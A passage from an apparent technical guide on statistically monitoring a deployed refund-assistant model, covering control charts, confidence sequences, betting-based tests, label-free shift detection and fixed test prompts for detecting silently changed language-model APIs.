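| 3 | 2.17% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.02% |
| 4 | 2.10% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.03% |
| 5 | 2.21% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.05% |
| 6 | 2.09% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.05% |
| 7 | 2.18% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.06% |
| 8 | 2.07% | 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.06% |
| 9 | 2.20% | 1.8 | 5.6 (alarm) | 2.08% (alarm) |

On day 5, for example, *C*⁺ is 1.4 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.8. The lower sum stays at zero throughout. No single day comes near the Shewhart chart's upper limit of 2.33%, yet both other charts raise an alarm on the seventh day of the fault. The CUSUM also suggests when the fault began, because *C*⁺ was last at zero on day 2.

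An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average run length of each of the two sums:

(e^(−2*Δb*) + 2*Δb* − 1)/(2*Δ*²)

where *Δ* is the shift in standard deviations minus *k*, and *b* is *h* + 1.166. For *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 and a one-sigma shift, *Δ* is 0.5 and *b* is 6.166, so the upper sum takes 10.3 days on average. With no shift, each sum raises a false alarm every 938 days, and the two together raise one every 469 days. The exact figure is about 465. The following table compares the three charts, assuming independent, normally distributed daily rates:

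| True shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, limits at 3 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | EWMA, *λ* = 0.1, limits at 2.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (days between false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 500 |
| 0.5 (days to detection) | 155 | 38 | 31 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA perform about equally well. Both detect small shifts much faster than Shewhart's chart, which is slightly faster for large ones. An operator who wants to detect both small and large shifts quickly can run a Shewhart chart beside a CUSUM, provided their combined false alarms stay within the alarm budget. The sequential methods in the next section are an alternative for the error rate among the 500 graded answers.

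### When one day resembles the next

All these figures assume the days are independent, but a postal strike that raises escalations on Monday will probably still raise them on Tuesday. This matters more for the CUSUM and the EWMA, because they add up a run of high days just as they would a fault. If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive days and halves with each further day, an average over a long stretch has a standard deviation 1.7 times as large as it would for independent days.

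Chang and Ghafariasl describe two common remedies for correlated observations. One is to keep only every tenth observation, for example, which weakens the correlation but makes the chart react ten times more slowly. The other is to forecast each value from the earlier ones and chart the forecast errors. The forecast can be yesterday's EWMA, or a more general time-series model if the errors are still correlated.

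Forecasts adapt to faults, though. Suppose a fault raises the escalation rate by 0.3 points and the forecast is an EWMA with *λ* = 0.3. The expected forecast error is 0.3 points on the first day, 0.21 on the second and 0.15 on the third. It soon approaches zero, even though the fault remains. A chart of forecast errors therefore has to catch a fault early.

Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, take a different route and ask what a chart can guarantee when nobody knows how the days are related. They chart a p-value for each day and raise an alarm when it is at most *α*. A p-value is valid if, on a normal day, it falls to *α* or below with a probability of no more than *α*. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first *m* days is then at most *mα*, because the chance that any of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.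 This holds however the days are related. Adding up the chances that the chart is still silent after each day gives the bound

average run length ≥ (1 + 1/*α*)/2

Three-sigma limits correspond to an *α* of 0.27%, so the guaranteed average time to a false alarm is about 186 days. If each p-value is also valid given everything that happened before, the guarantee rises to the usual 1/*α*, or 370 days.

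To guarantee 370 days under any form of dependence, the operator needs an *α* of 0.135%, which means setting the limits at 3.2 standard deviations instead of 3. This raises the average time to detect a three-sigma shift only from 2 days to about 2.4.

Nguyen and Wang simulated correlated data to test how close the bound is to the actual average run length. With *α* = 1%, the bound is 50.5 observations. The simulated average was 85 when consecutive values had a correlation of 0.1, and 120 when the correlation was 0.5. Each average comes from 100 simulated runs and is uncertain by about 10%. They also tested a chart that calculates the p-value for every strength of correlation and uses the largest. This chart guarantees an average run length of at least 100 observations, and its simulated averages were 124 and 280 at the same two correlations.

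The guarantee depends on valid p-values, so it does not correct for overdispersion. If the retailer calculates p-values from the binomial model, they fall to 0.27% or below on 22% of normal days, and the bound no longer applies. The retailer has to account for between-day variation when calculating the p-values.

The guarantee also does not extend to the ordinary CUSUM or EWMA, whose usual thresholds assume independence. Nguyen and Wang built smoothed p-value charts that remain valid when the values are correlated, but some of them were very slow to detect shifts. In one simulation, the values shifted by half a standard deviation, and a statistical test compared each batch of 40 to 60 values with a reference sample of 50. At *α* = 5%, the unsmoothed chart raised an alarm after about three batches on average, while the smoothed ones took between 5 and 125. For small shifts, it may be better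 to model the correlation and use an ordinary CUSUM on the forecast errors.

### When the baseline is itself an estimate

The calculations so far also assume that the operator knows the normal average and spread. In practice the operator estimates both, with the errors described in the previous section. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the standard guideline for setting up a chart, which is more than three months of daily rates.

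A retailer that has just changed its model does not yet have three months of data on it. Self-starting charts, which date from 1987, update the estimated average and spread with each new observation, so monitoring can begin almost at once. However, they detect only departures from the conditions at start-up. The retailer can also pool similar signals. If it opens in several countries at once, it can subtract each country's expected escalation rate from the observed rate, divide by that country's expected standard deviation and plot all the results on one chart.

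Estimation causes a further problem when the signal comes from a fitted model, because the model's parameters are also uncertain. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) addresses this for a chart that detects changes in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For each labelled case, the chart calculates how the model's parameters would have to be adjusted to fit that case better. These adjustments average to zero over the training data, because the model already fits that data as well as it can. If the relation changes, their average moves away from zero. The chart smooths the adjustments with an EWMA and combines them into a single distance from their normal average.

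An earlier way of setting the limit was to fit the model on half the data and calculate the distances on the other half. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit was the value that only one distance in 1,000 exceeded. Wu and Apley estimate that this requires at least 10,000 cases in the second half. They replace it with a nested bootstrap, which imitates both the fitting and the monitoring by resampling:

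1. Draw a new training set of the same size from the original data, with replacement, and refit the model.
2. Treat the cases left out of that draw, about 37% of the data, as future data. Resample from them many times and calculate the chart's distance at each time step.
3. Repeat both steps with many new training sets, and set the limit for each time step at the value that only 0.1% of all the simulated distances exceed.

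The left-out group is small, so its average is imprecise, and this adds variation that real monitoring would not have. Wu and Apley derive a correction for it. Without the correction, the simulated variance in their first experiment would have been about 25% too large, making the limit too high and the chart too slow to detect changes.

The first experiment used a simple linear model and 2,000 training cases. The new limits kept the false-alarm rate close to the intended 0.1% over 1,000 observations, while the earlier method's rate exceeded 6%. In the second experiment, a small neural network predicted the energy of a simulated mechanical system from 3,000 training cases, and the chart tracked only the 33 parameters of the network's last layer. The new limits again kept the false-alarm rate close to the intended level, while the earlier method produced nearly 100 times the intended number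 of false alarms when measurement noise was low.

The refund retailer could hardly use this chart on the language model itself, because the method needs labels and access to the model's parameters, and the first experiment refitted the model 100 times. The method would suit a small model that the retailer trained on its own labelled requests, such as one that predicts which ones need a human. It also assumes independent cases, and it controls the false-alarm rate at each time step, not the average run length. But Nguyen and Wang's bound implies that if the rate is at most 0.1% at every step, the average run length is at least about 500 cases, however closely consecutive values of the smoothed signal resemble each other.

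### Control charts on images and internal representations

A control chart can also track how unusual a model's inputs are, if each input is first reduced to a number. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), a team led by the US Food and Drug Administration, used this approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* to detect medical images of the wrong kind before a diagnostic model processed them. They used a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, measured how similar the list was to the average for normal images, and set three-sigma limits from the similarity scores of the normal training images.

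In the first task, normal images were horizontal slices from CT scans, and anomalies were slices in other directions. The best version caught 98% of the anomalies but also flagged 15% of the normal images, whereas three-sigma limits on normally distributed scores would flag 0.27%. With features from a network trained without labels, the chart caught only about 1% of the anomalies. The successful features came from a network trained on labelled examples of both kinds of slice, so this task does not show that the chart would catch an unforeseen kind of image.

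The second task is better evidence on that question. The network learned only to tell healthy chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and the chart then had to flag other kinds of image, such as ultrasound scans and X-rays of bones. It caught about 98% of them and wrongly flagged about 1% of the normal images. Children's chest X-rays were harder to separate from adults'. The chart caught 89% of them and wrongly flagged 11% of the adult images.

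Zamzmi and colleagues also simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. At most 1% of the images were of the wrong kind in the first month, rising to a few per cent in the second. A three-sigma chart of the daily average raised one alarm for the CT images, on day 37, and none for the chest X-rays. The CUSUM detected the change within one to four days, depending on the task and the value of *k*, and raised no false alarms in the first month. When the new images were children's X-rays, it also detected the change quickly but raised several false alarms beforehand.

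The comparison may exaggerate the CUSUM's advantage. Zamzmi and colleagues say they based the limits for the daily average on the mean and standard deviation of the normal images. If they used the standard deviation of single images, the limits were about ten times too wide for an average of 100 images. The absence of false alarms over 30 normal days is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a chart that gives a false alarm every ten or eleven days on average would have about a 5% chance of giving none in that time.

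*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* applied a Shewhart-type chart to the values in a late layer of an image classifier. For each new image, the chart measured how central these values were among those of reference images of the predicted class. It raised an alarm if the image ranked among the least central 5%, so the intended false-alarm rate was 5%.

The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right on about 90% of the test images. The charts flagged between 73% and 93% of the images from four classes it was not trained on, such as kangaroos and rockets. But they also flagged 30% to 54% of the ordinary test images, depending on the centrality measure and the size of the reference sample. Some of these extra alarms were useful, since the charts flagged on average 92% of the images that the classifier got wrong. However, the alarm rate on correctly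 classified images was still at least 25%, five times the intended rate.

The false-alarm rate probably exceeded 5% because the reference sample consisted of confidently classified training images, and many ordinary test images lay outside the region those occupied. A reference sample of ordinary images not used in training would bring the rate close to 5%, because the limit would be set so that about 5% of such images fall outside it, but the chart would then miss more of the unfamiliar images.

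## Estimating the error rate with confidence intervals that allow repeated checks

The assistant's error rate is estimated from a sample of 500 graded outputs a day, so chance alone moves it noticeably from day to day. A confidence interval shows how far the sample's rate may plausibly be from the rate among all outputs.

### What one day's grades can show

If the *n* graded outputs are a random sample and a share *p* of them are wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval is

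*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 20 wrong answers out of 500, the usual interval is 4% ± 1.7 percentage points, or about 2.3% to 5.7%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for low rates, gives 2.6% to 6.1%. Both ranges include 5%, so one day's sample isn't enough to tell whether the true rate has risen from 4% to 5%. If the graders found 25 wrong answers the next day, the usual interval would be 3.1% to 6.9%, which still includes 4%.

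If the operator drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. But for this particular interval, the probability that the true rate lies between 2.3% and 5.7% may not be 95%, because it also depends on which rates were plausible before sampling. Tomorrow's graded rate will fall inside today's interval only about 83% of the time, even if the assistant does not change, because tomorrow's sample has its own random error.

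The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If graders mark 1% of correct answers as wrong, a true error rate of 4% appears as almost 5%, and grading more outputs does not correct the difference.

To find out how many outputs people must grade, the operator chooses the rise to detect, the acceptable chance of a false alarm and the power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it has happened. For a test that looks only for increases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the required number is

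*n* = (1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ the raised one. For the refund assistant, *p*₀ is 4%:

| Error rate after the fault | Graded outputs needed | Days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 9,870 | 20 |
| 5% | 2,560 | 5 |
| 6% | 680 | 1.4 |
| 8% | 190 | 0.4 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many graded outputs. The formula also assumes that the normal error rate of 4% is known exactly. If that rate is estimated from a reference sample the same size as the new one, detecting a rise to 5% takes about 5,300 graded outputs in each sample.

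### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

These calculations assume that the operator tests once, with a sample size fixed in advance, but monitoring repeats the test every day. Each daily 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true error rate, so the chance that at least one of 30 independent intervals misses it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Only some of these misses cause false alarms. If the operator raises an alarm when the whole interval lies above the tolerable error rate, the chance of a false alarm within 30 days is about 53% when the true rate equals the tolerable rate, and lower when the true rate is below it.

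Pooling all the grades collected so far narrows the interval but does not solve the problem. Successive intervals then share most of their data, so their errors are correlated, and the chance that at least one interval has missed the true rate grows more slowly. That chance still reaches about 28% after 30 daily checks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

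Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the effect with simulated data. They calculated an ordinary lower bound, set to have a 10% chance of error, at up to 100 points in each sequence of 1,000 observations. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong in about the intended 10% of sequences, but the share in which it had been wrong at least once by then quickly exceeded 10%.

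An operator who plans 30 checks can divide the permitted error among them, as when monitoring many signals, so a total error of 5% leaves 0.17% for each interval. If monitoring has no planned end, the shares must shrink so that their sum stays within 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the share at each check, but the intervals did not narrow as data accumulated. They also tried making the share at the *i*th check proportional to 1/*i*². Those intervals did narrow, but they remained wider than those of methods designed for continuous monitoring.

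### How a confidence sequence works

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with a stated probability. Writing *C*ₜ for the interval after *t* observations, *θ* for the true value and *δ* for the permitted error, the two kinds of guarantee are:

- ordinary interval: for every *t*, P(*θ* is in *C*ₜ) ≥ 1 − *δ*
- confidence sequence: P(for every *t*, *θ* is in *C*ₜ) ≥ 1 − *δ*

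As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the key difference is that "for every *t*" is inside the probability statement. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back at least to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. They also prove that the definition is equivalent to requiring the interval to be correct, with the stated probability, whenever someone decides to stop. The operator can therefore check the interval after every grade, stop when the result seems alarming or collect more data, and the guarantee still holds.

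A simple confidence sequence follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent values between 0 and 1. Here a wrong answer counts as 1 and a correct one as 0. The construction has three steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality says that, after *t* grades, the observed error rate differs from the true one by *ε* or more with probability at most 2e^(−2*tε*²).
2. Allow an error of *δ*/(*t*(*t* + 1)) at step *t*. Because 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) equals 1/*t* − 1/(*t* + 1), the terms cancel when added, and the total over all steps is exactly *δ*.
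3. Set the probability in step 1 equal to the allowance in step 2 and solve for *ε*.

The result is an interval with a half-width of

*ε*ₜ = √(ln(2*t*(*t* + 1)/*δ*) / (2*t*))

With *δ* = 5%, the half-width after 2,500 graded outputs is about 6.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary interval. An observed error rate of 4% is compatible with any true rate from 0% to 10.2%, so this sequence is too wide to detect a rise to 5%. An operator who checks only at the end of each day can divide the permitted error among days instead of single outputs. This reduces the half-width to 3.8 points on day 5, but the intervals are valid only at those daily checks.

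Much of the excess width comes from adding up the errors of separate checks, which ignores how similar successive checks are. Howard and colleagues give a formula that avoids much of this waste. For values between 0 and 1, its half-width is

0.85√((ln ln(2*t*) + 0.72 ln(10.4/*δ*)) / *t*)

or about 4.2 points after 2,500 outputs. They recommend it only when a simple formula is essential, because their numerical methods give narrower intervals.

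The rest comes mainly from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold even for the most variable data. Grades vary most when half the answers are wrong, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. At an error rate of 4%, the standard deviation is only about 0.2. A method that estimates the variation from the data can therefore use a much narrower interval.

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced sequences with a width that scales with the variance of the data. Their guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample, as the ordinary interval's does. One such sequence has the half-width

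*s*√(2(*tρ*² + 1)/(*t*²*ρ*²) × ln(√(*tρ*² + 1)/*δ*))

where *s* is the standard deviation of the grades and *ρ* is a constant that determines the sample size at which the sequence is most precise. With *ρ* = 0.056, chosen for about 2,500 outputs, the half-width is 1.2 points:

| Method | Allows repeated checks? | Half-width after 2,500 outputs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | No | 0.8 |
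| Hoeffding's inequality, used once | No | 2.7 |
| Hoeffding's inequality with error *δ*/(*t*(*t* + 1)) | Yes | 6.2 |
| Closed formula from Howard and colleagues | Yes | 4.2 |
| Large-sample sequence that adapts to the variance | Yes, approximately | 1.2 |

Continuous checking need not make the interval much wider. Howard and colleagues found that one of their confidence sequences stayed less than twice as wide as the ordinary confidence interval over a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

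### Testing an error rate by betting against it

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct narrow sequences with an exact guarantee by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the true rate. To test whether the assistant's error rate is above 4%, the gambler starts with £1 and multiplies it after each grade by

1 + *λ*(*Z* − 0.04)

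where *Z* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and *λ* is the size of the bet. If the true rate is 4% or less, the gambler cannot expect to make money. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore raise an alarm at £20 with a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often anyone checks.

With *λ* = 0.52, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.5 and a correct one reduces it by about 2%. On a normal day, with 20 wrong answers out of 500, £1 shrinks to about 14p. With 30 wrong answers, £1 grows to almost £10, and after a second day like that it is well over £20.

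This bet is best for detecting a rise to 6%. The best bet for a rise to 5% is half as large and takes about 2,500 outputs on average to reach £20. That is close to the 2,560 needed for a single test, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the single test misses the rise 20% of the time. The operator rarely knows the size of a fault in advance, so practical methods adjust the bet based on earlier grades, which usually slows detection.

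To get a lower confidence bound, the operator runs the same game against every candidate rate, rejects those against which the gambler has reached £20, and takes the smallest remaining rate as the bound. In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that betting produced narrower intervals than the other methods they tested when the data had a small variance and an asymmetric distribution, as grades with few errors do.

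### Raising an alarm only when performance falls

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test whether a model has become worse than it was before deployment. They measure performance by its risk, which is the average of a chosen loss. The loss must have a known maximum and minimum. For the assistant, it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, which makes the risk equal to the error rate. Their procedure works as follows:

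1. Choose a tolerated increase in risk and a total chance of a false alarm, *δ*. Divide *δ* between the two bounds below, for example equally.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the original risk from a labelled reference sample. Since this sample has a fixed size, an ordinary bound is enough.
3. As new labels arrive, singly or in batches, update a lower confidence bound on the current risk. This bound must come from a confidence sequence.
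4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound on the current risk exceeds the upper bound on the original risk by more than the tolerated increase.

Suppose the retailer has 10,000 graded outputs from the reference period, of which 4% are wrong. With *δ* = 5%, the upper bound on the original error rate is about 4.4%. If the retailer tolerates an increase of one percentage point, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the current rate passes 5.4%. With the large-sample sequence above, a fault that began on the first day of monitoring and raised the rate to 8% would typically trigger the alarm after about 1,000 outputs, or two days. A fault that raised it to 6% would take about 27 days to detect. With a reference sample of only 1,000 outputs, the alarm threshold would be 6.2%, and the rise to 6% would probably never trigger the alarm.

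If the risk stays within the tolerated increase, the chance that the procedure ever raises an alarm is at most *δ*. A false alarm can happen only if the upper bound is too low or the lower bound is too high at some point, and the chances of these two errors add up to at most *δ*. The guarantee does not limit how long a real fault takes to detect.

The procedure is not triggered by harmless shifts, such as the arrival of Portuguese customers who get correct answers, because it measures the loss instead of the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this with a small network that recognised handwritten digits. They distorted the images in several ways and tolerated an increase of up to 10 percentage points in the error rate. Of these distortions, only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered an alarm, although people would arguably find it the least harmful. In another experiment,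 a model produced a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was 1 if the set left out the correct label. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

They also tested a monitor that checks whether the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It responded similarly to a slow drift that hardly affected accuracy and to one that substantially reduced accuracy. It missed a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because the data did not change after that.

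#### When the fault starts late

The procedure can handle a risk that changes over time if the confidence sequence allows for it. The betting method assumes a constant average, so Podkopaev and Ramdas used one of Howard and colleagues' sequences for drifting data. This sequence tracks the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began. In a simulation where the mix of classes changed every 200 observations, the procedure consistently detected the harmful increase in risk.

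Averaging over the whole period delays detection of faults that start late. Suppose the assistant runs normally for 100 days, and its error rate then jumps from 4% to 8%. The running error rate takes 34 days after the jump to exceed 5%. With the settings above, the lower bound passes 5.4% about ten weeks after the jump.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm when any test does. The test that starts on the first day of the fault contains no earlier data to dilute the fault's effect. A monitor that keeps starting new tests will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee becomes a minimum average run length, which is the average time before a false alarm. If the bound on the original risk is correct, this average is at least 1/*δ*, or 370 days for a new test each day with *δ* = 0.27%.

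The guarantee also depends on how the operator chooses the outputs to grade. If people grade mainly the conversations that customers complain about, the estimated error rate will be too high, and a change in customers' complaint habits can look like a fault in the system. The ordinary upper bound doesn't account for normal variation between days, so a reference sample taken from a few unusually good days can set the alarm threshold too low.

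### Replacing the labels with an error predictor

Some operators don't get labels in time to measure the error rate. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input alone. They then monitor the share of inputs with high predicted error.

The predictor should give higher scores to cases with larger errors, but it does not need to estimate the size of each error accurately. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data to choose two thresholds, one above which an error counts as high and one above which the predictor's score flags a case. They search for the pair that catches the largest share of high errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

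Suppose the retailer trains such a predictor, and it flags 5% of requests in the reference period. According to the grades, 3% of all requests were flagged and answered wrongly, and 2% were flagged but answered correctly. If the predictor later flags 9% of requests, the retailer subtracts the 2% of false flags and concludes that at least 7% of requests were answered wrongly. The full method also adds margins for sampling error.

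This conclusion assumes that false flags make up no larger a share of all cases than they did in the reference data. If the additional 4% are Portuguese requests that the assistant answers correctly, false flags have risen to 6% of all cases and the error rate has not changed. The retailer would need new labels to discover that the alarm was false.

The method can also miss concept drift entirely. If the retailer shortens its return window without updating the assistant, a predictor that sees only the requests will flag as many of them as before.

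Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They created the shifts by leaving some groups out of the training data and gradually reintroducing them. The detector caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is only approximate, because a shift counted as harmful for each detector if that detector's test would have raised an alarm using the true errors, so the two were scored on different sets of harmful shifts.

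They also used US census data to test models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a model on each state's 2014 data and applied it to the other states and to later years. The detector caught 48% of harmful shifts, while the simpler version caught 1%. Of the detector's alarms, 1.9% were false, and it took an average of about 430 observations after a harmful shift to detect it.

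The assumption about false flags held in only about half of these experiments. Amoukou and colleagues consider this acceptable because the excess was often less than one percentage point. For the refund assistant, however, the retailer tolerates an increase of only one point. The operator could subtract an allowance for the excess from the lower bound, but can't measure the excess without labels, and a large allowance would hide small faults.

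### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A small number of true labels can correct the errors of a predictor. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They combine a few true labels with many labels from another model, such as a language model acting as a judge.

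For the refund assistant, their estimate of the day's error rate would be

error rate found by people + *η* × (judge's rate on ungraded outputs − judge's rate on graded outputs)

The judge rates both groups, and the weight *η* determines how much its ratings count. Suppose people grade 500 outputs and find 4% wrong. The judge marks 7.4% of those outputs as wrong but only 7% of another 10,000, which suggests that the sample people graded was slightly worse than average. With *η* = 0.4, the estimate is 4% + 0.4 × (7% − 7.4%) = 3.84%.

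The judge in this example is much too strict, but its bias affects both of its rates equally and cancels out. If both groups are random samples of the same day's outputs, the estimate is therefore correct on average however poor the judge is, and the judge's quality affects only how precise the estimate is.

Zhang and colleagues derive the weight that gives the most precise estimate:

*η* = covariance of the human and judge ratings / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the judge's ratings)

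where *n* is the number of outputs graded by people and *N* the number rated only by the judge. The following table applies it to two invented judges, with *n* = 500 and *N* = 10,000:

| Judge | Best *η* | Equivalent number of human grades | Equivalent number if *η* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks 7% as wrong, catches 75% of errors | 0.40 | 700 | 370 |
| Marks 4.5% as wrong, catches 90% of errors | 0.76 | 1,540 | 1,270 |

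Relying fully on the weaker judge's ratings would be worse than ignoring them. Even giving the ratings the best weight does not guarantee an earlier alarm, because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The confidence sequence must allow for this wider range, which makes it less precise. Zhang and colleagues show that the method speeds up detection only when the gain in precision outweighs this loss.

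The weight is estimated from the previous 60 time steps. It must not depend on the current step's data, because that could bias the estimate. With this restriction, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within the chosen limit, regardless of the judge's accuracy.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was usually 25%. A stricter limit would delay all the alarms. In an image-classification task with gradually increasing noise, the average risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

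Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that answered questions from several standard tests. From step 200 they introduced harder questions, and the average risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor that used only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. The combined monitor's result depended on the model that supplied the extra labels:

| Model supplying the extra labels | Average alarm step, *η* = 1 | Average alarm step, *η* estimated from past data |
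|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the alarm came about 170 steps after the risk passed the tolerated level, compared with about 250 for true labels alone. With the weakest model and a fixed weight, the benefit almost disappeared. In a further image experiment with an inaccurate predictor, the fixed weight could delay the alarm, while the estimated weight performed about as well as using only true labels.

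The guarantee requires new labels at every step. If people grade outputs only once a week, the operator can treat each week as one step, but alarms will take longer. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that uses estimates from unlabelled data at the steps between labels. It detected the change sooner than true labels alone, but its guarantee again relies on an assumption about how often the predictor wrongly flags good outputs after a shift.

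## Sending fixed test prompts to detect a changed model

If the refund assistant's error rate rises, the model may have changed or customers may be asking harder questions. The operator can tell which by sending the same test prompts at intervals and testing whether the answers still come from the same distribution. Because the prompts stay fixed, a difference points to a change in the model or the software that serves it.

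Detecting a changed model matters most to a retailer that rents its model through a supplier's programming interface (API). Suppliers retrain models, compress them to save money and move them to other hardware. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies in which such services changed substantially, often without notice to users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) also mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

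The retailer can send the prompts straight to the supplier's model or through the whole assistant. When they go through the assistant, a difference may also come from the retailer's own instructions or the policy text the assistant retrieves. If only the test through the assistant raises an alarm, the retailer should look at its own changes first.

### A permutation test on twenty readings

The same prompt can produce different answers even when the model has not changed. A model normally picks its words at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The probabilities also fluctuate a little, because a server processes each request together with others and successive requests may go to different hardware. The operator therefore has to test whether a difference in the answers exceeds this ordinary variation.

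Suppose the retailer asks the assistant ten times whether a customer can return shoes worn once, and the replies have between 41 and 58 words. A week later, ten replies to the same question have between 60 and 75 words. A permutation test then works as follows:

1. Pool the 20 readings.
2. Divide them into two groups of ten in every possible way. There are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways.
3. Calculate the difference between the two group averages for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

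The two sets of readings do not overlap, so only the real division and the same division with the sets swapped qualify. The two-sided p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.001%.

With three readings on each side, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%. Four on each side lower that limit to 2.9%. With hundreds of readings, the software tries a few thousand random divisions instead of all of them.

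The test works for any shape of distribution, but it assumes that the readings would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. Ten readings from a quiet night and ten from a busy afternoon may differ because of server load, so both sets should cover the same hours. An operator who tests every hour at a 5% threshold will get about 440 false alarms a year, and needs a stricter threshold or a sequential test like those in the previous section.

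### Comparing what the model writes

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether one chosen behaviour has changed. They give each prompt to the original and the current model, and a scoring program rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, *φ*, learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which model. As in the betting method of the previous section, each new prompt multiplies a gambler's money, here by

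(1 + *φ*(original model's score) − *φ*(current model's score)) / e^*ε*

The alarm again sounds when £1 has grown to £20. The tolerance *ε* works as a charge on every bet. With *ε* = 0.0038, the gambler loses about 0.4% per prompt and can profit only if the models differ enough to cover this loss. Richter and colleagues chose that value because it was the measured distance between a model and the same model with different sampling settings.

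Researchers removed the safety training from three small models by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and saved ten versions of each at different stages. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of cases within 2,000 answers, even for the versions closest to the original. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a translation audit, the test needed only about 100 answers to distinguish Llama 3 from a multilingual model, but the multilingual model was a much better translator, with an average quality score of 0.30 compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.

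A scoring program limits the audit to behaviour the operator has decided to measure. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare general features of the text, such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. For word count, the test calculates the share of texts in each sample at or below each possible length, then takes the largest gap between the two shares.

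Dima and colleagues mixed texts from an older OpenAI model with texts from its successor and tested how small a change in the mixture they could detect. With 22,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts detected 84% of two-percentage-point changes but no one-point changes. The one-point changes were missed because replacing 1% of the texts can widen the gap between the word-count distributions by at most one point, and the test requires a gap of about 1.3 points at that sample size. The successor's texts were about 2.7 times as long as the older model's, so word count would probably be less sensitive to a small modification of a single model.

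Comparing whole samples can still reveal changes that a reader would miss. Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's system prompt that called the model the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" but told it to ignore the description. Individual book reviews looked ordinary, but their average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test detected the change easily with 3,000 reviews per sample. A line about being the happiest model also lowered the average, to 0.48.

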